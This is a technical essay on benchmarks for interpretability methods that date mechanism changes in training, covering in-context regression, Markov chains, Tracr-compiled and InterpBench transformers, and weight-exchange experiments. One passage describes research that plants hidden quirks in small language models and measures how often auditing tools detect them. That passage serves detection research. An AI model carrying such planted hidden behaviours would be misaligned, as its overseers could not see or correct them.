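Suppose there are only two training tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The network has seen one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$, and must predict $y$ for another input of 1. Ridge regression predicts $0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48$. The task average instead weights each task by how well it fits the example. The squared error is $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$ for $w = 1$ and $(0.6 + 1)^2 = 2.56$ for $w = -1$. Dividing these by $-2 \times 0.25$ gives exponents of −0.32 and −5.12, so the weights are about 0.726 and 0.006. The task $w = 1$ gets 99.2% of the total weight, and the prediction is $0.992 - 0.008 = 0.98$.

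Ridge regression and the task average give clearly different predictions after one example, but their predictions may be close after a long prompt. After ten examples with $x = 1$ and an average $y$ of 1, ridge regression predicts 0.98 and the task average predicts 1.00. The predictions stay far apart if the true task is new, such as $w = 0.5$, because ridge regression approaches the right answer as examples accumulate while the task average approaches 1. Carroll and colleagues therefore tracked each network's loss on new tasks.

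When $M$ was between 16 and 128, this loss first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose towards that of the task average, as the network moved from the general solution to one that fitted its training tasks better. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. With very few tasks, the networks went directly to the task average, and with 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that shifts towards accuracy during training, and they estimate complexity with the local learning coefficient.

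They date each run by the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest, which was 2,570 for $M = 16$, 3,300 for $M = 46$ and 14,700 for $M = 128$. They saved checkpoints at least every 100 steps, so the minimum is easy to locate. But the minimum marks when the network was closest to ridge regression, and the change away from it still takes some time after that. The rule also produces a date when there was no transition. With an unlimited supply of tasks, the lowest loss came at step 150,000, the end of training, because the network never left ridge regression. A tester who copied all these dates into an answer key would penalise methods that correctly reported no transition. Runs without a transition would be more useful as null controls, at least after the network has reached ridge regression.

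All of this evidence comes from outputs. Carroll and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on the outputs of all their networks together. One of the two leading directions matched the difference between the predictors, although the analysis did not use their formulas. They warn that even random drift can produce turning points in such plots, and they trust the ones they found only because they coincide with the changes in loss. They also say it's unclear whether the networks follow either predictor faithfully on every input. The evidence mainly shows which function the networks compute before and after the change, and a network could compute either function in several ways.

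### A change of strategy that keeps half the circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) document in more detail what happens inside the network during the transition. They trained a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Each input showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image to be labelled. One of the first two images always belonged to the same class as the third. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or learn which label belonged to each class.

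The network first learned to copy, then switched to what Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. In this strategy, it remembers which label belongs to the class but needs that label to appear in the prompt. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy determined the network's answer. A network that copies gives the swapped label, and one that remembers gives the original. Copying dominated early in training and remembering at the end, but both were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The test can show when the two were evenly balanced, but it would be misleading to call that the moment of replacement because they overlapped for so long.

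Both strategies use the second layer in the same way. Its heads attend to a label that matches the new image and copy that label to the output. The strategies differ in the information the first layer attaches to each label. For copying, first-layer heads attend to the previous position, so each label carries information about the image next to it. For remembering, they attend to the label's own position. Singh and colleagues think this lets the heads turn a label into a typical image of its class, though they couldn't verify this directly.

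Experiments that moved weights between checkpoints established the layers' separate roles. After the initial flat period, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training left the network's behaviour much the same. Fixing the first layer at its state in one checkpoint stopped the behaviour from changing after that point. Unlike the regression experiments, these experiments identify both what changed and what stayed the same.

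The shared layer also explains how the remembering strategy, which eventually replaces copying, can first help copying to form. Copying needs both layers, and neither helps much without the other. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could succeed. The network learned very slowly, but when they supplied a finished second layer from the original run, it learned to copy quickly. In ordinary training, the remembering strategy develops more slowly and helps to build that layer, which copying can use as soon as the first layer is ready.

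There was an obvious confound, since the borrowed layer came from a network that had once copied. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data that only the remembering strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled copying, but only if they took it from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Earlier it wasn't ready, and later it had probably become too specialised. They use the word "coopetition" for this mixture of cooperation and competition, and they capture it in a small model with the loss

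$$\bigl(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Here $a$ stands for the first-layer part of copying, $d$ for the first-layer part of remembering, and $b$ and $c$ for the parts they share. Starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ forms all products of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only if all its parts do. The last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete. The constant $\mu$ prevents copying from bringing the loss to zero on its own. $d$ takes longer to learn than $a$ because it has more entries. In simulations, $a$ nearly reaches its target and then returns to zero.

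If $\mu$ is zero, copying should last. Singh and colleagues tried to produce this case in the real network by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the one to be labelled, which makes copying easier. Copying then persisted to the end of training. This result supports the model and gives testers a closely matched run in which copying isn't replaced.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from $K$ different chains, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network can use four strategies, and probability theory gives the exact predictions for each:

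- **1-Gen** predicts each state according to how often it has appeared in the sequence.
- **2-Gen** looks at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state.
- **1-Mem** uses the frequencies of states to work out which training chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's stored table.
- **2-Mem** does the same but identifies the chain from pairs of neighbouring states.

For example, after the sequence A, B, A, B, A, 1-Gen favours A because it is the more frequent state, whereas 2-Gen predicts B because B has always followed A. Unlike the memorising strategies, both also work on chains the network has never seen.

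Gibson and colleagues summarise the results in a diagram with training time along one axis and data diversity, measured by the number of chains, along the other. A single network can cross a boundary in time, and a tracking method should detect that crossing. A boundary in data diversity separates networks trained on different data, so no network crosses it during training.

| Number of training chains | Order of strategies during training |
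|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, then eventually 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, which remains |

The left column gives the boundaries in diversity, and the right column gives the transitions in time. If there are enough chains for the abrupt change to 2-Gen to happen, it takes about the same number of steps however many there are. Memorisation takes longer with more chains, and the lower threshold, 94, depends on which of the two happens first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of 2-Gen, the threshold roughly doubled. Close to the threshold, the order is down to chance. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some switched to 2-Gen early and others hadn't done so after 50,000 steps, so a tester couldn't tell which history a network had even from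 a full description of the data.

The upper threshold of 7,000 is less certain. Gibson and colleagues got it by extrapolating how long 2-Gen lasts before memorisation replaces it, and another method gave about 5,000. Their criterion for that replacement is unusually strict, since they count a network as memorising only once its training loss falls below the lowest value 2-Gen could achieve, which is impossible without memorisation. This avoids dating the replacement too early but may date it too late, because memorisation has to start before the loss can fall that low.

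Measurements inside the networks agree with the comparison of outputs. In 1-Gen, the first attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence. In 2-Gen, it focuses on the previous state, and the second layer attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Researchers call this circuit an induction head. In 2-Mem, the first layer also focuses on the previous state, but the second averages information over the sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network made predictions for the other chain.

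### How independent the dates are

The published dates for modular addition may be circular. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by examining the finished network, then used them to measure the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss therefore measures how much of the final solution was present at each step. If the network had briefly generalised with frequencies 3 and 20 before moving to its final five, restricted loss could have stayed high throughout that period, and the answer key would have no entry for the earlier solution. A probe trained to read $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ could miss it for the same reason. Agreement between the probe and the answer key would then be weak evidence for a date, because both are based on the final frequencies.

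Part of this problem is easy to fix. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that deletes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest result, and its curves look broadly similar. He and colleagues measure how concentrated each neuron's Fourier coefficients $v_i$ are, with

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i^4}{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 if a single coefficient is responsible for everything and $1/n$ if $n$ coefficients contribute equally. Neither measure needs to know the final frequencies, but both still assume that Fourier components are the right things to look for.

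They may also miss differences between Fourier algorithms. The Pizza algorithm's scores differ from the Clock's by the factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. This factor averages about 0.64 over all inputs, so both algorithms' scores contain the waves that restricted loss keeps. If a network changed from one algorithm to the other, restricted loss might stay low throughout.

Intervening on the measured quantity gives better evidence than only observing it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. Their progress measure is the share of attention that goes to the correct positions, so computing it requires knowing the solution. It rose while the loss was still nearly flat. When they multiplied the attention to those positions by 10 from the start of training, the network learned faster, and when they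 multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. The measure therefore tracks something that affects when the transition happens, though it could miss other changes that matter.

A sharp drop in loss can date a transition without any theory of the mechanism, but it may still be unclear what changed. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a network to fill in missing entries of a matrix, and its loss dropped sharply at about step 15,000. Before the drop, the network copied the entries it could see and put zeros in the gaps. Afterwards it filled the gaps accurately, and its attention heads followed rows and columns. It did better than nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method, so it wasn't simply carrying out that method, but the study doesn't identify the algorithm it used. A tracking method tested on this task could therefore be scored on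 the date it gives for the transition, but not on its description of the new mechanism.

The regression and Markov chain tasks avoid much of the circularity because their solutions come from probability theory rather than from trained networks. For example, ridge regression is the best predictor for Gaussian tasks regardless of what a transformer learns. Researchers can date the change by comparing the network's outputs with the formulas, without looking at its weights or activations. If a probe or dictionary applied to the activations also finds a change at that point in training, the two sources of evidence are largely independent.

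However, a formula for the outputs only shows when the function changed. Gibson and colleagues found that a network can also learn 2-Gen without an induction head. When they forced the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence, the network could still learn 2-Gen if its activations had enough dimensions. The outputs would look the same for both mechanisms, so an answer key based on outputs alone would record no transition if a network switched between them. To detect the switch, a tester would also need the attention measurements and interventions.

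For modular addition, He and colleagues derived the Fourier solution from the equations of training. Their analysis starts with very small weights, where each neuron's frequencies develop almost independently. Suppose that the neuron's input weights contain a wave of height $\alpha$ and phase $\varphi$, and its output weights contain a wave of the same frequency with height $\beta$ and phase $\psi$. With modulus $p$ and $D = 2\varphi - \psi$, the heights follow

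$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

Training also moves $D$ towards zero. Larger waves grow faster, so a frequency with a small initial advantage soon outgrows the others. If all the waves start at the same height, the frequency with $D$ closest to zero comes to dominate. In principle, a researcher could therefore predict a neuron's final frequency from its initial weights.

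The proofs answer the objection that researchers see Fourier waves only because they look for them, but they don't confirm when the transitions happen during training. They assume that the network trains on every possible pair, so there are no unseen examples and no grokking, and they mostly replace ReLU with squaring. The three stages described by He et al. are still an interpretation of measurements from a training run.

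Gibson and colleagues come closest to an independent check on timing. They worked out how quickly an induction head should form in a simplified transformer. For networks trained only on the last prediction in each sequence, the time should grow in proportion to $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. With 1,024 states instead of 512, the transition should therefore take about 1.8 times as long to occur. They dated the transitions by the sudden drop in loss, which doesn't presuppose an induction head, and the dates followed the predicted pattern in both the simplified network and a more standard transformer without its first MLP. The theory doesn't fully account for networks trained with more sophisticated optimisers or ways of encoding position, so it doesn't provide the same support for dates in those networks.

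## Transformers built to carry out a known program

For the tasks above, researchers had to work out what each network had learned, and some of their answers may be wrong. They can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first and then compiling it into a network's weights or training a network to follow it.

### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Each of its basic operations corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program starts with two sequences, `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. It builds new sequences from them with two kinds of operation:

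- **Elementwise operations** act on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `indices + 1` turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.
- **Select and aggregate** together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it. If a position has marked three others that hold 10, 20 and 30, it receives 20.

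A RASP program can't repeat a step as often as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Anyone who writes a RASP program for a task can therefore count the layers and heads that are enough to solve it.

Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of these sizes on eight tasks. The best network for each task reached at least 96% accuracy, but only one, which counted how often each token occurred, had attention patterns that fully matched the program's. Networks trained to sort did just as well with one layer fewer than the program needed. They had apparently learned to count the tokens of each kind, which works when the alphabet is small. A RASP program for a task is therefore a poor guide to how a network trained on that task will solve it, and testers who want a network to follow the program have to make it do so.

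### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives each "x" the value 1 and every other token 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the values at the selected positions.

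Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values each node can take. The list is finite because Tracr limits the vocabulary and the input length.
3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
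5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. These are perpendicular to all the others, and no other variable uses them in any layer.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The number of dimensions a variable needs depends on how Tracr encodes it. A numerical variable needs one dimension, which holds its value. A categorical variable needs a dimension for every possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and zeros in the rest. The residual stream in the compiled example has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

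Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. Tracr requires a special token before position 0. The first attention layer does nothing, since the program starts with an elementwise operation. The first MLP then writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the `is_x` dimension.

The second attention layer does the averaging. An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tracr sets the score to 100 for marked positions, 0 for unmarked ones and 50 for the special token. The "c" at position 2 marks positions 0, 1 and 2, so each of these gets the weight

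$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

The special token's weight is below $10^{-21}$. It matters only when a position marks nothing, because the weights must still sum to 1. The head applies the weights to `is_x`, which gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension. The last MLP does nothing, and the network outputs the value in this dimension.

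| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions marked | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Someone testing an interpretability method on this network knows every variable, the layer that computes it and the direction that holds it. They can therefore catch mistakes that would go unnoticed in an ordinary network. For example, `is_x` holds the same information as the input dimension for the token "x", so a probe could read `is_x` perfectly before the first MLP, although the network hasn't computed it yet.

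### Why compiled networks are poor stand-ins

Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its activation space for the task. Its features don't overlap, so there is no superposition. They also lie exactly along the axes of the residual stream, so a person can find them by checking the activations one number at a time.

Another neural network can be trained to recover a program from a compiled transformer's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained one on about 533,000 random programs and their compiled weights. When they tested it on 1,000 new sets of weights, 73% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect this to carry over directly to ordinary networks, whose weights are dense and much less structured.

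An interpretability method might likewise succeed on compiled networks only because their features are easy to find. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They suggest rotating the residual stream so that the features no longer line up with its axes, although the features would still be perpendicular to each other. They also warn that a good method might fail on compiled networks because it depends on something only real networks have. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists several of Tracr's architectural assumptions that modern language models violate, such as the absence of normalisation.

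Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They squeezed the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$ with a single matrix $W$, which the network applies whenever it writes to the stream and reverses approximately, with $W^\top$, whenever it reads. They kept all the other weights fixed and trained $W$ to minimise the average over inputs $x$ of

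$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\bigr) + \sum_i \lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the compiled network's output, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed versions. The second term penalises the compressed network for computing something different along the way.

The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well after compression from 14 dimensions to 6. At 8 dimensions, the variables needed for the task mostly kept their own dimensions. The network dropped the input dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't require it to distinguish, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. Compression can therefore produce superposition in a network whose original features are known.

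Compression can also change how the network represents its variables. One compiled program sorts a list by computing each number's target position and moving it there. In the list 30, 10, 20, the number 30 belongs at position 2, counting from 0, which the compiled network stores as (0, 0, 1). The compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number instead. It sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

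Whether the compressed network still follows the original program depends on which maps from activations to variables the tester accepts. For example, a linear map can turn three indicators, such as (0, 0, 1), into a single number, such as 2, but no linear map can recover the three indicators from the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Lindner and colleagues concede that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression. Components whose weights are all zero stay that way during compression, so unused parts of the network remain unused.

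### Training a network to follow a program

Gradient descent produces more realistic weights, but testers then need some way to make the network follow the program. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, found one by turning interchange interventions into a training objective. They decide in advance which part of the network, $\Pi(V)$, will represent each variable $V$ of the program. They then choose two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. They run the program on the base but give $V$ the value it takes on the source, and do the same in the network with the activations of $\Pi(V)$. If $I(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of model $M$ after this swap, the loss is

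$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(I(P, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the program and $N$ is the network. Training on correct answers alone would not be enough, as one of their examples shows. A tiny network has to answer yes only if two inputs, $p$ and $q$, are both 1. One hidden unit should represent $p$ and the other $q$. The units compute

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

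and the network answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. Now take the base $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and the source $p = 1$, $q = 0$, and swap in $h_1$ from the source. The program now has $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, so its answer is yes. The network has $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so its answer is no.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the program and the network give the same output. Here it was 81.25% (26 of 32 possible swaps). A single training update on the loss above raised it to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

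Training with this loss swaps only the parts that represent a variable, so it does not constrain the rest of the network. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-node network in which just one node should compute $3x + 2$. Suppose that the intended node does compute $3x + 2$, but a second node adds $x$ and the third subtracts $x$. The output is correct for every input, and it is still correct when the intended node is swapped. With base 1 and source 4, that swap gives $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, as the program requires. But swapping only the second node changes the output from 5 to $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$, although that node has no role in the program.

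Gupta and colleagues added a second loss to prevent this. For any component $U$ that represents no variable, the strictness loss is

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\bigr),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. It penalises the network if a swap in $U$ moves the output away from the right answer. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

The strictness loss still allows outside components to add a constant to the output. Its original form also swapped only one of these components at a time, so another could learn to act as a backup. Gupta and colleagues later changed the procedure to swap a random subset at once, half of the components on average.

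### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers. Gupta and colleagues built 85 of them from programs compiled with Tracr, 26 of which they generated with GPT-4. They based the other on a circuit found in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The networks usually have more attention heads than their compiled counterparts, so some heads lie outside the circuit.

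Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until interchange intervention accuracy and its strict counterpart both reached 100% on validation data. The strict score is the share of swaps in outside components that leave the output unchanged. Many of the 69 models they added later fell just short of 100%, often by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether components outside each circuit affected the network's outputs. In the main models, swapping one of these components changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse. The 9% came from the network for the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. When the researchers replaced all the components outside that network's circuit at once with their average activations, none of its outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About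 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

Setting single components to zero also caused problems. For one task, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed every output. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can create activations that the network never produces on its own. Still, Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct. The circuits are most trustworthy under the swaps used in training. If a tracking method that responds to average activations detects a change in a component that the answer key lists as inactive, the method might be right.

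### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared the semi-synthetic networks with compiled ones and with networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the "x" program, they used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how much the networks' weight distributions differed. The ordinary network's distribution differed from the semi-synthetic one's by 0.16 and from the compiled one's by 6.87. Two networks with almost the same distribution could still compute very differently, because the distribution doesn't show how the weights are arranged.

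A second comparison used ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, at several levels of strictness. Each time, the components ACDC rejected were replaced with their average activations, and the remaining accuracy was measured. Over five tasks, the semi-synthetic networks' accuracy had an average correlation of 0.80 with the ordinary networks' accuracy, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. ACDC also found circuits more easily in compiled networks than in semi-synthetic ones, which suggests that tests on compiled networks make methods look better than they are.

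The models are still very different from ordinary language models. They are very small, each performs a single task, and those built from Tracr programs have no normalisation layers. Their circuits are also tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the role of every component in 84 of these circuits, a total of 163 components, or just under two per circuit on average.

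The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, checked 84 of the 86 models before reusing them. They excluded one because the released network was defective and another 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight models they kept. Many of the programs apply one operation to each number, such as doubling or squaring it, which probably explains most of the duplicates. Tan and colleagues also used the same training procedure on 30 new programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable networks.

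### Ranking methods that find circuits

Because the circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could score automatic methods for finding them, using the AUROC for separating connections in the circuit from those outside it. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or connections to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, and a variant uses integrated gradients to smooth these estimates.

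| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The last column compares ACDC's score on a random task with the other method's score on a random task, counting ties as half. An earlier study, which used few tasks and mostly circuits that researchers had identified by hand, had found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on nodes. The two methods differed clearly on InterpBench. ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing on connections is statistically significant but very small. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the last row that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC, but 16 tasks are too few to rule out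 a modest difference.

The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100%. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, although the version with integrated gradients did well. Networks trained in the ordinary way might therefore produce a different ranking.

Gupta and colleagues didn't test feature dictionaries on InterpBench. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The training constraints also apply to whole attention heads and MLPs, so the answer key identifies the component that represents a variable but not the variable's direction within that component. Testers would need that direction to score a dictionary feature or a probe's weights. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying the constraints to smaller subspaces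 in future.

### Adding the missing history

A semi-synthetic network, unlike a compiled one, has a training history, but only its final state has passed the tests. At earlier checkpoints, it may follow part of the program and compute the rest in some other way. Testers could record both intervention accuracies at every checkpoint to measure how closely the network follows the program, but they couldn't tell from these scores how it computes the rest. In Geiger and colleagues' example, the accuracy of 81.25% doesn't identify the procedure the network uses to reach its correct answers.

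*Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces 35 sparse transformers trained on natural language, with checkpoints from every 10% of training. Researchers can use the models' neurons as a reference when they test feature dictionaries. Unlike with transformers built to carry out a known program, nobody specified an algorithm for these models or decided when it should appear. The checkpoints therefore record a real training history, but researchers don't know in advance which algorithms the models learn or when.

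Compiling programs into transformers can provide the states before and after a change in mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b" in different ways. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. Pairs like this may be easy to find. In a sample of 10,000 of Thurnherr and Riesen's random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program, while only about 5% were exact duplicates. Some of these pairs differ only trivially, for example in how they treat negative numbers that never occur. Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 variants of each of their six permutation programs, which gives many possible endpoints for a single task.

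To get a network from one known program to another, experimenters would have to train a network that follows the first until it follows the second. They would know when they changed the training objective, but they would need interventions to find out when the network switched programs. Fine-tuning a compiled network also produces a series of checkpoints, but the compiler guarantees which program the network follows only at the first checkpoint.

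## Changes planted at a known training step

Experimenters can plant a change in at least four ways. In each case they know what they did and when, but they don't always know which mechanism the network ended up with.

| What the experimenters do | What they know without checking | What they still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data at a set step | The step and the new data | Whether the mechanism changed, and into what |
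| Fine-tune a compiled model | The step, the new data and the original mechanism | What fine-tuning did to that mechanism |
| Exchange parts of the weights between two runs | The exact weights before and after the exchange | Which circuit forms as training continues |
| Change the program that interchange training enforces | The step, the old program and the intended new one | When the network adopts the new program, and whether it fully drops the old one |

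### Changing the data

Experimenters can change any model's training data, but this method gives them the least information about the result. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network's mechanism unchanged. For example, a classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them might keep using the grass after fine-tuning on images where the grass doesn't help. If the answer key listed a new mechanism from the step when the data changed, a tracking method that correctly reported none would lose points.

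The effect of a planted change can also depend on when it is made. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which degrading the data early in training left permanent deficits, but degrading it in the same way later did not. A planted change that has been checked at one step may therefore not work the same way at another.

They also need a control for the step itself, because the network might have changed at that point anyway. *Forking* (2026) studies what happens when a language model starts to reuse its training data. Once the reuse begins, training loss falls while validation loss, measured on separate text, rises. In a control run that was still on its first pass through the data at about step 350, the two losses stayed close together, so the split was a response to the reuse. The researchers knew when the reuse began, but not which part of the network was responsible for the split.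 To find it, they screened many internal measurements for ones that followed the reuse under every schedule, then disabled the component that these pointed to.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned a compiled counting model. The model could still count afterwards, and finding the wrapper it had learned required inspecting the network.

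The way experimenters plant a change also affects how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models trained to imitate another model's outputs. Quirks were also usually harder to detect when the researchers included them in the model's normal post-training data than when they added them afterwards.

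These experiments planted behaviours rather than mechanisms, but the same problem could affect tests of tracking methods. A method that detects changes planted in one way may be detecting traces of the planting procedure instead of the changes themselves. Testers can guard against this by planting the same change in several ways.

### Exchanging weights between two runs

In July 2026, Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, reported experiments that combined weights from separately trained networks. The networks were one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59 from half of the possible pairs. All the weights of such a network form one long vector, $\theta = r u$, where the magnitude $r$ is the vector's length and $u$ is its direction. Truong took checkpoints from two runs, A and B,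 before either had grokked, and combined them into two chimeras:

$$r_B u_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_A u_B.$$

Truong then trained each chimera further to see whether its final circuit resembled A's or B's.

Truong identified circuits by the Fourier frequencies in the embedding. Separately trained networks settle on different frequencies, so they have different power spectra, which record how strong each frequency is. The similarity of two spectra is the cosine between them, which is 1 if they have the same shape and 0 if they share no frequencies. A chimera's score is

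$$\text{lean} = \text{sim}(\text{chimera}, B_{\text{final}}) - \text{sim}(\text{chimera}, A_{\text{final}}),$$

so a negative score means that its final circuit is closer to A's. Separately trained networks had an average similarity of about 0.2, so a chimera that ended up with exactly A's spectrum would score about −0.8.

For multiplication, Truong first had to reorder the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, the new order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are the successive powers of 3. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their positions, counted from 0, so the circuit's waves become regular. Two artificial circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998 in the usual order and 0 in the new one.

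The experiment used ten pairs of runs for each task, and no run appeared in more than one pair. The table gives the average lean.

| Chimera | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's magnitude | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| B's direction, A's magnitude | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| A random direction, at the same angle from A's as B's is | −0.031 | −0.051 |

In all 40 chimeras of the first two kinds, the final circuit was closer to that of the run that supplied the direction. Exchanging magnitudes only multiplies every weight by the same number. For example, if A's weights were (3, 4) and B's were (0, 10), the magnitudes would be 5 and 10. The chimera with B's direction and A's magnitude would be (0, 5), which is B at half its size. The result therefore shows only that rescaling a checkpoint doesn't change which circuit it tends to form. Rescaling did modestly affect when the network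 grokked, moving the timing about 30% of the way towards the other run's.

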